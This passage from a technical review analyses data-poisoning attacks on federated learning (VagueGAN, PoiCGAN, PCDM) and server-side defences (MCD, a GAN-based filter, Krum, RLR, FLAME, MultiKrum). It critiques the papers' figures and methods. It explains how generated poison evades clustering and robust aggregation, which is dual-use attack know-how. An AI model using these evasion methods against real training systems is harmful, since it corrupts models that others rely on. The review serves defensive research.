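| Label flipping | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
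| Label flipping with PoisonGAN | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Light noise | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Heavy noise | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| VagueGAN | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

VagueGAN is the only attack here that PCA and UMAP almost always miss. With six malicious clients, MCD found an average of 5.8, PCA 0.9 and UMAP 0.7.

PoisonGAN was no harder to detect than ordinary label flipping, which is what its mechanism would suggest. The underlying centroids show the same thing. Averaged over the 80 rounds, the malicious and honest groups were about 27 units apart under label flipping, 26 under PoisonGAN and 3 under VagueGAN. (Each attack has its own projection, so these distances are only roughly comparable.)

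Four other detectors also failed to separate VagueGAN's clients from honest ones. CONTRA and DnC compare the directions of updates, while LoMar and FedDMC sort clients into clusters. According to the paper, its versions of LoMar and FedDMC flag clusters made up mostly of known malicious clients, but a real server wouldn't know which clients are malicious. Their failure despite this advantage is fairly strong evidence that VagueGAN is well hidden from defences that cluster clients.

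With MCD running, accuracy under VagueGAN rose by 1.99 points, from 85.87% to 87.86%, close to the 87.97% of an unattacked model. The gain is hard to interpret because the two accuracies may come from different set-ups. The detection experiments used 20 clients, but the starting figure is the same as in the 60-client simulation.

The detection tables also don't show how many honest clients MCD removed by mistake. The high final accuracy doesn't rule out such mistakes, because with IID data the server could exclude several honest clients without losing much accuracy.

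### What MCD requires

The trusted client needs clean data that resembles what the other clients hold. If the server runs the trusted client itself, it needs its own data, as it does for REFD, which tests uploads on a reference set. MCD also has to store individual uploads, or at least their projections, so it doesn't work with secure aggregation.

Waiting 80 rounds leaves 40% of a 200-round training run unprotected. This is tolerable against VagueGAN, because Sun and colleagues found that accuracy recovers after a few rounds with few malicious uploads. In the runs they plotted, MCD caught the attackers at its first inspection, which left 120 rounds for accuracy to recover.

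A bigger practical problem is that measuring a footprint takes many uploads. In the 20-client experiment, each client uploaded about 20 times in 80 rounds. With 1,000 clients and ten sampled per round, each would average less than one upload over the same 80 rounds. A client with a single stored upload has a footprint of exactly zero, which MCD would treat as an extreme case of VagueGAN. Even with two uploads, the expected footprint is only about 70% of its value with many. A server would at least have to set a minimum number of uploads and wait longer for rarely sampled clients. For a phone keyboard with millions of users, the method looks impractical.

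Non-IID data could cause false alarms too. A client that holds mostly one class may train on images nearly as uniform as a GAN's output, and its centroid will also be off-centre. The detection experiments used only IID data, so they don't show how often this happens.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that MCD's main weakness is its reliance on the attacker applying the same VagueGAN model consistently. They say a more dynamic version of VagueGAN, or one combined with an adaptive strategy, would be much harder to detect. A small footprint results from how this particular GAN behaves, and poisoning does not require it.

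### A generator trained at the server

The defence by Zafar and colleagues judges each upload in the round it arrives, so it doesn't depend on an upload history. They name one earlier defence that used a GAN at the server, which needed real validation data to train on. Theirs doesn't, because the global model already contains information about every class.

While the sampled clients train, the server copies the current global model into the discriminator of a conditional GAN and keeps it fixed. The generator $G$ receives random noise $z$ and a class label $y$, and learns to make images that the global model assigns to that class:

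$$\min_G\;\mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[-\log p_{w_t}(y\mid G(z,y))\big]$$

The server's GAN works like PoisonGAN's, except that the server leaves the labels unchanged and uses the images to test the uploaded models. The server generates the same number of images for every class and records each model's accuracy or loss on them.

The paper tries three rules for deciding which uploads to accept:

- **Fixed threshold:** accept every upload that scores above a constant.
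- **Adaptive threshold:** accept every upload that scores above the round's average.
- **Clustering:** split the scores into two groups and accept the larger group.

The server then combines the accepted uploads. Unlike MultiKrum and the trimmed mean, the adaptive threshold and clustering do not require an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

### Results against robust aggregation

Zafar and colleagues simulated 100 clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were malicious. They used a parameter $\alpha$ to vary how evenly the classes were spread across clients. The data is nearly IID at $\alpha = 100$, while most clients hold only a few classes at $\alpha = 0.1$.

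They used four attacks. In the random noise attack, all malicious clients add the same large noise to their updates. Sign flipping reverses the update and multiplies it by five. Inner product manipulation uploads a scaled, reversed copy of the attacker's estimate of the average honest update. In the label flipping attack, malicious clients move every label up by one, train on the relabelled data and multiply the update by four.

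These are test accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data ($\alpha=1$) and 30% malicious clients. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all uploads.

| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Inner product manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 87 | 11 | 62 | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 87 | 16 | 82 | 70 | 10 |
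| Trimmed mean | 87 | 14 | 81 | 55 | 10 |
| Geometric median | 87 | 22 | 83 | 75 | 10 |
| MultiKrum | 88 | 16 | 85 | 69 | 10 |
| GAN, fixed threshold | 51 | 53 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| GAN, adaptive threshold | 85 | 86 | 86 | 85 | 86 |
| GAN, clustering | 87 | 85 | 86 | 82 | 86 |

The adaptive threshold and clustering kept accuracy within a few points of normal, while each robust aggregation rule let accuracy collapse under at least two attacks. The adaptive threshold caught at least 98% of malicious uploads in all four cases. MultiKrum caught between 49% and 83%, even though the researchers had given it the true malicious share.

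The advantage is much smaller for label flipping, which is the closest of the four attacks to GAN-generated poisoning. On CIFAR-10, MultiKrum reached 85% accuracy and the GAN filters 86%. With 20% of clients malicious, all the robust aggregation rules stayed within about three points of their normal accuracy on all three datasets. The filter made a large difference only at 30%, and only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where most of the other rules fell to around 10%.

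None of the four attacks used GAN-generated poison, so the filter is untested against PoisonGAN and VagueGAN. Three of the attacks tamper with the update directly, and the scaling makes the label flipping attack partly model poisoning as well. Zafar and colleagues' threat model allows the attacker to know the defence, but none of the four attacks uses that knowledge. They leave targeted attacks and adaptive attackers to future work.

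### Honest uploads that the filter rejects

The fixed threshold was too high for CIFAR-10. It caught every malicious upload only because it rejected nearly all uploads, including 97% of honest ones. As a result, the global model classified only about half of the test images correctly.

The adaptive threshold rejects honest clients even when nobody is attacking, because some uploads are always below the average. At $\alpha=1$ and without an attack, it rejected 17% of honest uploads on MNIST, 38% on Fashion-MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. When 30% of clients uploaded random noise, the figure for CIFAR-10 fell to 4%.

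The filter rejects fewer honest clients during an attack because malicious uploads lower the average score, which it uses as the cutoff. If seven honest uploads score around 90% on the synthetic images and three malicious ones score 10%, the average is 66%, far below every honest score, and the filter separates the two groups perfectly. If all ten are honest, the average is around 90% and the filter rejects about half of them.

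This matters for subtle attacks. If honest scores vary around 90% with a standard deviation of two points, and a fifth of the uploads are malicious and average 89%, the threshold is 89.8%. If the scores are normally distributed, the filter accepts about a third of the malicious uploads and rejects almost half of the honest ones. VagueGAN might well produce similar scores, because its clients train on correctly labelled images and lower accuracy only slightly. The high detection rates in the paper come from attacks that make an upload much worse at classifying, so we shouldn't expect similar rates against subtle attacks.

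Uneven data makes the filter worse. At $\alpha=0.1$ on Fashion-MNIST, with no attack, the adaptive threshold rejected 64% of honest uploads and clustering rejected 74%. The global model ended at 10% accuracy in both cases, which is no better than guessing. A client with mostly shirts will upload a model that predicts "shirt" too often, so the model will score badly on a test with equal numbers of every class. If the server rejects such clients, the global model may never learn from their data. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that its filters preserve benign contributions in all scenarios.

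The defence's computing time is difficult to judge because Zafar and colleagues report only how many training iterations the generator needed, not how long they took. On CIFAR-10 the number fell as federated training progressed, quickly with nearly IID data and more slowly with uneven data. The server does this work while the clients train, so it may add no delay if the server is fast enough. The defence certainly takes more computation than REFD, which only runs the uploads on existing images, or MCD, which projects them and calculates a few averages.

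### When the global model is already poisoned

The global model supplies the labels for the synthetic test, with no independent check, so an upload's score measures how far it agrees with that model. Agreement is nearly the same as accuracy when the global model is good, and Zafar and colleagues explicitly assume that it starts out reliable and uncontaminated.

If a targeted attack has taught the global model to classify 3s as 8s, an image of a 3 satisfies the generator's objective for the label "8" as well as an image of an 8 does. Some of the server's test images labelled "8" may therefore be 3s. An honest client's model, trained on real 3s, would recognise them and score lower, while a malicious client's model would give the expected answer and pass. In the worst case, the filter would reject the clients that could correct the poisoning. This argument is based on how the generator is trained.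 Nobody has measured the effect here, and it depends on how many 3s the generator produces.

An untargeted attack such as VagueGAN's would probably not reverse the test in this way, because a global model that is two or three points less accurate still gets most class boundaries right. It is more likely that malicious uploads would score almost as well as honest ones, as described above.

The first few rounds are a problem even without an attacker, because the server, like PoisonGAN's attacker, needs a fairly accurate global model to guide its generator. Zafar and colleagues suggest starting from a pre-trained model, training first on a few trusted clients, or using robust aggregation until the global model is good enough. The first two require some of the trust or data that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Robust aggregation requires neither, but it may not keep out an attack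 like VagueGAN, which is designed to start in round one and look like an honest client.

The September 2025 revision of the method, retitled *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, keeps the assumption, since it still takes its synthetic data from the global model. Dou and colleagues instead build their synthetic dataset only once, from the sequence of global models in the opening rounds. Poison that arrives later can't change the dataset, but any that gets in during those rounds stays there for the rest of training. In *FedFG* (2026), the server averages generators supplied by the clients and uses the result to produce synthetic features, on which it tests each client's classifier. Because it averages the generators before filtering out any clients, a malicious client may be able to influence its own test.

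## PoiCGAN: a conditional GAN that flips labels as it generates

MCD, the defence that looks for overly consistent clients, found all four label-flipping clients in each of ten runs, whether or not the clients used PoisonGAN's generated images. PoiCGAN, published by Liu and colleagues in March 2026, also relies on wrong labels. Liu and colleagues wanted the resulting local models to look much more like those of honest clients. They built on the data generation in *PoisonGAN* and, as in VagueGAN, kept the generator imperfect.

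PoiCGAN is a targeted attack with one source class and one target class. PoisonGAN's attacker generates source-class images and then changes their labels, whereas PoiCGAN builds the mislabelling into the training of a conditional GAN. The discriminator learns to accept source-class images as genuine examples of the target class, so the generator learns to produce source-class images when given the target label.

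### How the discriminator learns the wrong label

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of steel by surface defect, and the attacker wants it to call scratches "patches". A malicious client trains its discriminator on three kinds of pair:

- real scratches with the label "patches", which it should accept as real
- real images of every other class with their correct labels, which it should also accept
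- generated images with the label "patches", which it should reject as fake

Only the mislabelled scratches differ from what an ordinary conditional GAN would receive. With $s$ for the source class and $t$ for the target class, the discriminator minimises

$$L_D=-\mathbb{E}_{x_i,\,i\neq s}[\log D(x_i\mid y_i)]-\mathbb{E}_{x_s}[\log D(x_s\mid t)]-\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z\mid t)\mid t))]$$

The generator should then try to push $D(G(z\mid t)\mid t)$ towards 1. But the paper prints its loss as

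$$L_G=-\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z\mid t)\mid t))]$$

which has the wrong sign. This loss is smallest when $D$ is 0, so a generator that minimised it would learn to make obvious fakes. The same term appears in the discriminator's loss, so the two networks would be cooperating. Removing the minus sign fixes the problem. The pseudocode repeats the mistake, but the sample images in the paper do come to resemble the source class as training goes on, so the experiments presumably used a correct loss.

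### What the generator should learn

Liu and colleagues wanted a generator that produces only source-class images. Their discriminator doesn't quite enforce this, because it also accepts real patches with the label "patches". The paper doesn't calculate the resulting mix of images, but the batch sizes determine it.

In each step of the pseudocode, the client draws $b$ source-class images and $b$ images from the other classes. With $K$ equally common classes, $b/(K-1)$ of the other images belong to the target class. The source class's share of the real images labelled $t$ is therefore

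$$\frac{b}{b+b/(K-1)}=\frac{K-1}{K}$$

and an ideal generator would reproduce this mix:

$$p_{\text{gen}}(x\mid t)=\frac{K-1}{K}\,p_s(x)+\frac{1}{K}\,p_t(x)$$

With six classes, five sixths of the generated images would be scratches and one sixth would be patches. (The discriminator receives slightly more real images than fake ones under this label, so it would end at 6/11 instead of 1/2, but that doesn't change the generator's optimum.)

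The equal batches matter. The paper's prose describes drawing once from the client's data and then changing the source-class labels. This would make the two classes equally common under the target label, so half of the "poison" would be correctly labelled.

If a sixth of the data is clean, the attack is only slightly weaker and may even be easier to hide, since honest clients also train on patches labelled "patches". A generator with mode collapse might never produce patches at all. Either way, an attacker could get most of this output by generating scratches with an ordinary conditional GAN and changing their label, much as the malicious clients did in the experiment by Mapakshi and colleagues. Flipping the labels automatically saves a step, but there's no obvious reason it would make the samples more damaging or better hidden.

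### A theory of flipped labels in conditional GANs

Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, derived a similar mixture for a different setting. In their case the shared model is itself a conditional GAN, and malicious clients flip labels to corrupt it. If a share $\alpha$ of the clients relabels source-class images with probability $p$ and gives them $r$ times the normal weight, the global generator's output for the target label becomes

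$$\tilde P_t=(1-\beta)P_t+\beta P_s,\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha p r\,\Pi_s}{\Pi_t+\alpha p r\,\Pi_s}$$

where $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ are the two classes' shares of the data. With equal classes, $\alpha=1$, $p=1$ and $r=K-1$, this gives $\beta=(K-1)/K$, the same mix as above. PoiCGAN's private GAN therefore trains as if every client were malicious and counted each flipped image $K-1$ times. For six classes that is $\beta=5/6$, the most extreme setting that Shah and Ghosh tested.

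Their main claim is that such an attack does more damage than its visibility suggests. They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. For small $\beta$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_s\|\tilde P_t)\approx \mathrm{KL}(P_s\|P_t)-\beta\,\chi^2,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P_t\|\tilde P_t)\approx\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how different the two classes are. The output moves towards the source class in proportion to $\beta$, but its deviation from the true target class grows only with $\beta^2$. Halving $\beta$ halves the damage and cuts the deviation to a quarter.

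The proof assumes the two classes overlap. If no image could belong to both, the deviation would be exactly $-\ln(1-\beta)$, which is close to $\beta$ when $\beta$ is small, and the advantage would disappear. Scratches and patches are probably nearer to this case than the theory assumes.

The experiments don't confirm the formula either. Since $\tilde P_t$ is at least $(1-\beta)P_t$ everywhere, the deviation cannot exceed $-\ln(1-\beta)$, which is 0.69 at $\beta=0.5$. Shah and Ghosh measured 82.09 at that setting on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Either their estimate of the divergence is far off or the generator changed in ways the mixture doesn't describe.

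Their Fréchet Inception Distances are easier to interpret. On FEMNIST, at $\beta=5/6$, the distance rose only from 28.4 to 30.1 for all classes together, but from 31.7 to 89.4 for the target class. An average over many classes hides an attack on one of them, just as overall accuracy does for a classifier. The attacker keeps PoiCGAN's generator, though, so a server can't run this check and has to judge the local models instead.

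### The experiments on industrial images

Liu and colleagues tested PoiCGAN on three sets of industrial photographs:

| Dataset | Subject | Training images | Test images | Clean accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEU-CLS | Steel surface defects | 1,260 | 540 | 94.4 |
| InsPLAD-fault | Faults on power lines | 2,250 | 146 | 88.4 |
| Kylberg | Surface textures | 3,920 | 560 | 99.2 |

The experiments used 20 clients, eight of them malicious (40%), and the server combined ten local models per round with FedAvg. Training ran for 200 rounds, and from round 50 onwards the malicious clients trained only on poisoned samples. Malicious clients can also scale up their updates. On NEU-CLS, this raised the ASR but greatly reduced accuracy, so the main experiments did not use scaling.

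PoiCGAN's ASR averaged 83.97% over the three datasets. The researchers compared it with the label flipping of Tolpegin and colleagues, a model-poisoning attack that alternates malicious and benign updates, and a distance-aware attack that looks for the easiest target class. PoiCGAN's average was between 15.57 and 30.8 points higher than theirs. The abstract wrongly gives 83.97%, PoiCGAN's own ASR, as the margin over these attacks. Mean accuracy under PoiCGAN was 85.13%, which is 8.87 points below that of the clean models, while the other attacks lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on average.

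The 15.57-point lead over the best rival is probably only three or four images per dataset. Some classes have only 20 to 33 test images, so a single image moves the ASR by three to five points. The InsPLAD-fault results under a defence are all multiples of 1/23, which suggests a source class with 23 test images, and the Kylberg results are all multiples of 5%, which fits 20. NEU-CLS should have 90 test images per class, but its results under a defence are also multiples of 5%, and 90 images can't produce an ASR of 25%, so the researchers seem to have used a smaller set there too.

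The comparison with label flipping may also be unfair because the two attacks poison different amounts of data. In the original design by Tolpegin and colleagues, malicious clients flip only the labels of the source class and keep the rest of their data clean. If Liu and colleagues' label-flipping clients did the same, they poisoned about a sixth of their data on NEU-CLS, while PoiCGAN's clients poisoned all of theirs. That difference could explain a higher ASR even if the GAN contributed nothing.

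The rival attacks' large accuracy losses are also odd. When Tolpegin and colleagues flipped the labels of one class with 40% of clients malicious, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about four points. A loss of more than 20 points means that the attacks also damaged many classes they didn't target, so these versions may not represent the originals well.

PoiCGAN's own errors on Kylberg don't seem to stay largely within the source and target classes, though Liu and colleagues say they do. The paper lists six classes for this dataset but describes it as 28 textures with 160 images each, which matches its total of 4,480 images. With 28 classes, the source and target would make up only 7.1% of the test images. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to roughly 90%, a larger drop than misclassifying every image in both classes would cause.

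### Why more generator training first helps and then hurts

Liu and colleagues varied the length of generator training on Kylberg. Accuracy tended to rise with longer training, while the ASR rose and then fell. They chose 200 rounds of generator training, which gave an ASR of 80%.

A barely trained generator produces images with few features of the source class. When the local model trains on these images with the target label, it learns little about real source-class images, so the attack success rate is low. It also learns to associate meaningless patterns with the target label, which lowers its accuracy on other classes.

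After long training, the generated images closely resemble real source-class images, and the attack becomes ordinary label flipping. Liu and colleagues argue that it then conflicts directly with the honest clients, who train on nearly the same images with the correct label. The honest clients' updates push the weights the opposite way and cancel part of the attack. Images that share only some source-class features might avoid part of this opposition.

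This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The attack has to change how the model classifies real source-class images, and honest clients' updates will counteract any such change. An imperfect image has less in common with real ones, so those updates counteract its influence less, but it also does less to change how the model classifies real images. The best training length depends on whether the counteraction or the effect shrinks faster as images become less realistic. The evidence for a peak comes from one dataset on which each test image accounts for five points, so a difference of one or two images between settings wouldn't mean much.

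The setting of 200 may not suit the other datasets either. After the same number of training rounds, the generated images were best on InsPLAD-fault and worst on Kylberg. The researchers also tuned PoiCGAN's settings on these datasets but ran the rival attacks with the settings from the papers that introduced them, which probably widened the gap.

Each client may also have too few images to train a GAN well. If the 20 clients share NEU-CLS equally, each has 63 images, of which ten or eleven belong to the source class. Psychogyios and colleagues had far more images and still needed special measures to stop their discriminator from memorising them. A GAN trained on ten images of scratches may just reproduce them, which would again amount to label flipping.

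### How well the local models blend in

Liu and colleagues measured concealment on InsPLAD-fault as the inverse of the distance between the average poisoned model and the average honest one. PoiCGAN scored 375, compared with 67 for label flipping, 58 for the alternating attack and 66 for the distance-aware attack. Its distance was therefore about one-sixth that of the other attacks, although distances from different projections are only roughly comparable.

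They attribute this to changing images and labels together, which makes the poisoned samples look to the model like clean data from the target class. In the last layer, training on a real patch moves the weights of the "patches" node towards the patch's feature vector $h_t$, and training on a generated image moves them towards that image's vector $h_g$. The two updates are similar if $h_g$ is close to $h_t$, but such an image would do little to make the model call real scratches "patches". The attacker therefore faces a trade-off between attack success and concealment, and 375 would require a generator whose images fall somewhere between the two classes, or one that produces many real-looking patches.

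The training set-up makes the high score harder to understand. If malicious clients train only on the generator's output, every image they use has the target label. A local model trained that way should start to predict the target class too often, unlike one trained by an honest client on a normal mix of classes. REFD, the defence that checks whether a model's predictions are balanced, is meant to catch this bias, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it. The malicious clients may also have kept some of their clean data, despite what the paper says.

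### Krum, RLR and FLAME

Liu and colleagues tried three defences, each on a different dataset. All figures are in per cent:

| Dataset and defence | Measure | Label flipping | Alternating attack | Distance-aware attack | PoiCGAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kylberg, Krum | ASR | 15.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |
| | Accuracy | 86.9 | 91.8 | 86.3 | 87.8 |
| NEU-CLS, RLR | ASR | 25.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
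| | Accuracy | 88.0 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 77.3 |
| InsPLAD-fault, FLAME | ASR | 8.7 | 13.0 | 8.7 | 56.5 |
| | Accuracy | 88.6 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 86.2 |

PoiCGAN's mean attack success rate (ASR) was 67.17%, against 16.23%, 21% and 29.57% for the other attacks. The table pairs each dataset with only one defence, so it can't show whether FLAME is stronger than Krum or InsPLAD-fault is harder to attack.

**Krum** keeps only the upload closest to its neighbours, and its guarantee doesn't hold for four malicious uploads, the average per round here. When set to tolerate four, it compares each upload with its four nearest neighbours. If the malicious uploads are nearly identical because the clients share a generator, each has three neighbours at almost no distance and only one honest neighbour. Krum then selects one of them as long as they are less than twice as far from the honest uploads as the honest uploads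 are from each other. Clients that flip labels on their own varied images don't get this advantage, which might explain their ASR of only 15%. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report how often Krum chose a malicious upload.

**RLR** (robust learning rate) comes from *Defending Against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020). The server takes a vote on every parameter, counting each update as $+1$ or $-1$ according to its direction. If the absolute value of the sum reaches a threshold, the server takes a normal step for that parameter. Otherwise it reverses the step, on the assumption that an attacker caused the disagreement.

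Malicious clients win the vote more easily when honest clients disagree. With a threshold of four, four malicious clients lose if all six honest ones oppose them, because the votes sum to only two. If the honest clients split three to three, the votes sum to four and the malicious direction passes. Clients with about 60 images each probably disagree on many parameters. RLR also did poorly against the distance-aware attack, and PoiCGAN's 15-point lead over that attack amounts to three images if the source class had 20. PoiCGAN also left the least accurate model in this test, 17.1 points below the clean one, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that it hardly affects the main task.

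*FLAME* (2021) introduced a three-step defence against backdoors. The server compares the directions of the updates and keeps a cluster that contains more than half of them. It then shrinks any update longer than the median and adds random noise to the global model to remove any backdoor the first two steps missed. The noise matters against well-hidden attacks. In one test, the attackers varied their share of poisoned data to make malicious models harder to distinguish from honest ones. The backdoor's success rate was 100% with clustering alone and 0% with the full defence.

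*FLAME* removed backdoors when 40 of 100 clients were malicious, but it assumes an honest majority and stopped working when more than half were malicious. If the server in Liu and colleagues' simulation draws its ten clients at random, at least five are malicious in about 32% of rounds. In those rounds, FLAME can't form a cluster of six without including a malicious model. This can't fully explain PoiCGAN's success, because the other attacks had the same share of malicious clients and FLAME held their success rates to 13% or less. PoiCGAN misled the model on 13 of 23 source-class images and the best of the other attacks on three, a gap too large for the small test set alone to explain. Repeated runs would show how much of the gap depends on which clients the server drew.

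### Accuracy without the source class

Another problem is that the accuracy figures under FLAME apparently leave out the source class. No whole number of correct answers out of all 146 test images gives 88.6%, 87.8% or 86.2%, but these figures match 109, 108 and 106 correct answers out of the 123 images that remain without the 23 in the source class. The clean accuracy of 88.4%, however, matches 129 correct answers out of all 146.

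Leaving out the source class is a reasonable way to measure damage to other classes, but only if the clean model's figure leaves it out too. With FLAME, PoiCGAN seems to lower accuracy by only 2.2 points. The model classified at most 10 of the source class's 23 images correctly, so including them puts its accuracy at no more than 116 out of 146, or 79.5%, and the drop at 8.9 points or more. An operator who tracks overall accuracy would see this larger drop, and evading that kind of monitoring is one of the attack's stated goals.

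### The missing GAN baseline

The paper reviews PoisonGAN and VagueGAN but does not test them, and none of the rival attacks it does test uses a GAN. It would be even more useful to compare PoiCGAN with an ordinary conditional GAN whose source-class images the attacker relabels by hand, using the same number of poisoned samples. If that did equally well, the modified discriminator would add nothing. Running the attack with fewer malicious clients under each defence would also help. Liu and colleagues varied the malicious share on InsPLAD-fault without a defence and found the ASR rose steeply with it. Eight clients out of 20 is a much larger share than most attackers could expect to control, and it is close to or beyond the limits of all three defences.

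## PCDM: replacing the GAN with a diffusion model

PoiCGAN keeps the GAN but changes what it learns. Sun and colleagues, who developed VagueGAN, instead gave up on GANs because their own defence, MCD, had revealed that a GAN's samples, and the models trained on them, vary too little. They ended their paper on MCD by calling for generators without this drawback, and in May 2026 they proposed one, the Poisoning-Oriented Conditional Diffusion Model (*PCDM*).

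The attack otherwise works like VagueGAN. It is untargeted, and a malicious client replaces its own images with generated ones under the original labels.

### How a diffusion model generates images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a real image $x_0$ and adds random noise in many small steps until nothing of the image is left. After $t$ steps the result is

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

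where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, typically over about 1,000 steps. It also adds a small amount of fresh noise at each step, so two runs rarely end at the same image.

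A diffusion model trains without a discriminator. A GAN's generator can fool its discriminator with a few convincing images, but a diffusion network is trained to denoise every image in the training set, and its error rises if it ignores some of them. This makes mode collapse much less likely. Small datasets are still a problem because the network may memorise them. If 100 clients split CIFAR-100 equally, each has 500 images, or about five per class.

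### A perturbation vector and larger steps

A good diffusion model, like a good GAN, is useless to a poisoner because its images are clean data. PCDM therefore includes two changes that are meant to keep the images flawed.

They first added a random vector $v$, which they call the poisoning vector. During training, the network minimises

$$\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0+v)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\;t\big)\big\|^2$$

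where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The network therefore learns from images that already contain $v$, and the attacker adds $v$ again at each step of generation. The mean of $v$ shifts the images and its standard deviation controls how much they fluctuate. Larger values do more damage, but also move the local model further from honest ones.

*PCDM* includes a proof that $v$ leaves the noise-adding process unchanged, which is supposed to explain why the images keep their original features. But the proof assumes its conclusion by replacing a step that may depend on $v$ with one that doesn't. The training formula also contradicts that conclusion, because it adds noise to $x_0+v$, not $x_0$. The features may well survive if $v$ is small, but the proof doesn't establish this.

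The formula doesn't include a classifier either. Like the noise left in VagueGAN's samples, $v$ is random, so nothing steers it towards features that would mislead the global model.

The second change, "jumping diffusion", uses far fewer steps and adds more noise in each, so the total stays about the same. Most of the experiments used 20 steps. The paper's target for the final $\bar\alpha_t$ is around $e^{-5}$. Reaching it in 20 equal steps means replacing about 22% of the image's variance with noise at each step, compared with about 0.5% with 1,000 steps.

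Steps this large are hard to undo. The slightly cleaner image is easy to estimate after a small step, but after a large one, many different images could have produced the same noisy image, and the network's best estimate is close to their average, which is blurry. The generated images therefore stay vague, as the researchers wanted. They found that more steps or longer training made the images more realistic and the attack better hidden but less damaging.

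Sun and colleagues found the same trade-off with VagueGAN's suppression factor, but the mechanism has a firmer theoretical basis here. Large steps limit image quality even if the network makes the best possible predictions, whereas the suppression factor disappears from the theoretical optimum.

### Computing cost

Using fewer steps also saves time. Training PCDM and generating 3,000 CIFAR-10 samples took 211 seconds, compared with 1,445 for standard diffusion and 189 for VagueGAN. If standard diffusion used 1,000 steps, PCDM used a fiftieth as many but still took about a seventh of the time, presumably because most of the remaining time goes into training the network.

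PCDM needed about 3.4 GB of memory, as much as standard diffusion, while VagueGAN needed just under 3 GB. The researchers present PCDM as suitable for wireless devices with limited resources, but they took these measurements on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. They suggest that an attacker with weak devices could train the model elsewhere and send it to the malicious clients. The attacker also has to run this computation only once, before federated training starts.

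### Accuracy compared with VagueGAN

The paper describes a simulation with 100 clients, 20 of which the server samples in each of 200 rounds. The researchers varied the malicious share from 5% to 30% on four datasets, with IID and non-IID data, for 32 settings in total. PCDM reduced the global model's accuracy more than VagueGAN did in 25 settings and less in five, and the two tied in the other two. The differences were mostly small. On CIFAR-10, PCDM lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points more than VagueGAN did.

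CIFAR-100 gave the most mixed results. These are test accuracies in per cent:

| Malicious share | VagueGAN, IID | PCDM, IID | VagueGAN, non-IID | PCDM, non-IID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.7 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| 5% | 51.5 | 52.1 | 51.0 | 49.7 |
| 10% | 48.3 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 47.0 |
| 20% | 42.4 | 44.7 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| 30% | 39.4 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 37.2 |

VagueGAN did more harm than PCDM in four of the eight attack settings, and PCDM's average lead was only about 0.1 points. The paper claims that PCDM is consistently more effective, particularly on complex datasets like CIFAR-100, but in its own results PCDM's lead was least consistent on the most complex of the four datasets.

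The comparison has a bigger problem. In every setting, the accuracies for VagueGAN and the five other rival attacks match those in Sun and colleagues' earlier paper after rounding. The earlier simulation had 60 clients and sampled ten per round. A new run with 100 clients would not reproduce all of those figures to one decimal place, so the group probably reused them. Either PCDM also ran with 60 clients and the description is wrong, or the researchers compared attacks from two different set-ups, in which case a lead of a point or less means very little. The PCDM paper states that all the attacks used the same data partitions and random seeds, which fits only the first explanation.

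The researchers included a control that the VagueGAN experiments lacked. They replaced the malicious clients' data with images from an ordinary diffusion model, without the poisoning vector or the larger steps. These images did little damage on most datasets but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, which the researchers attribute to the clients' limited data and not to anything harmful in the images. PCDM's generator learns from the same limited data, so part of its damage on CIFAR-100 probably has the same cause.

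### Robust aggregation and the price of MultiKrum

The group also tested PCDM against three robust aggregation rules, using a larger network, ResNet-18. MultiKrum averages the uploads closest to their neighbours. SignGuard groups updates by direction and filters out those of unusual length. LASA, which Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024) designed in *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, sets the smallest entries of every update to zero. It then checks each layer of the network separately and drops clients whose updates for that layer are unusually long or short, or have an unusual balance of positive and negative entries.

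The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the drop in percentage points:

| Dataset | Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 30% malicious | Drop at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 90.25 | 88.79 | 87.61 | 84.73 | 5.52 |
| | MultiKrum | 83.51 | 83.40 | 83.11 | 82.79 | 0.72 |
| | SignGuard | 89.90 | 87.69 | 87.30 | 85.32 | 4.58 |
| | LASA | 91.95 | 89.54 | 88.82 | 85.84 | 6.11 |
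| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 65.99 | 63.59 | 60.73 | 55.26 | 10.73 |
| | MultiKrum | 52.66 | 52.38 | 51.69 | 50.68 | 1.98 |
| | SignGuard | 63.64 | 61.73 | 60.89 | 56.83 | 6.81 |
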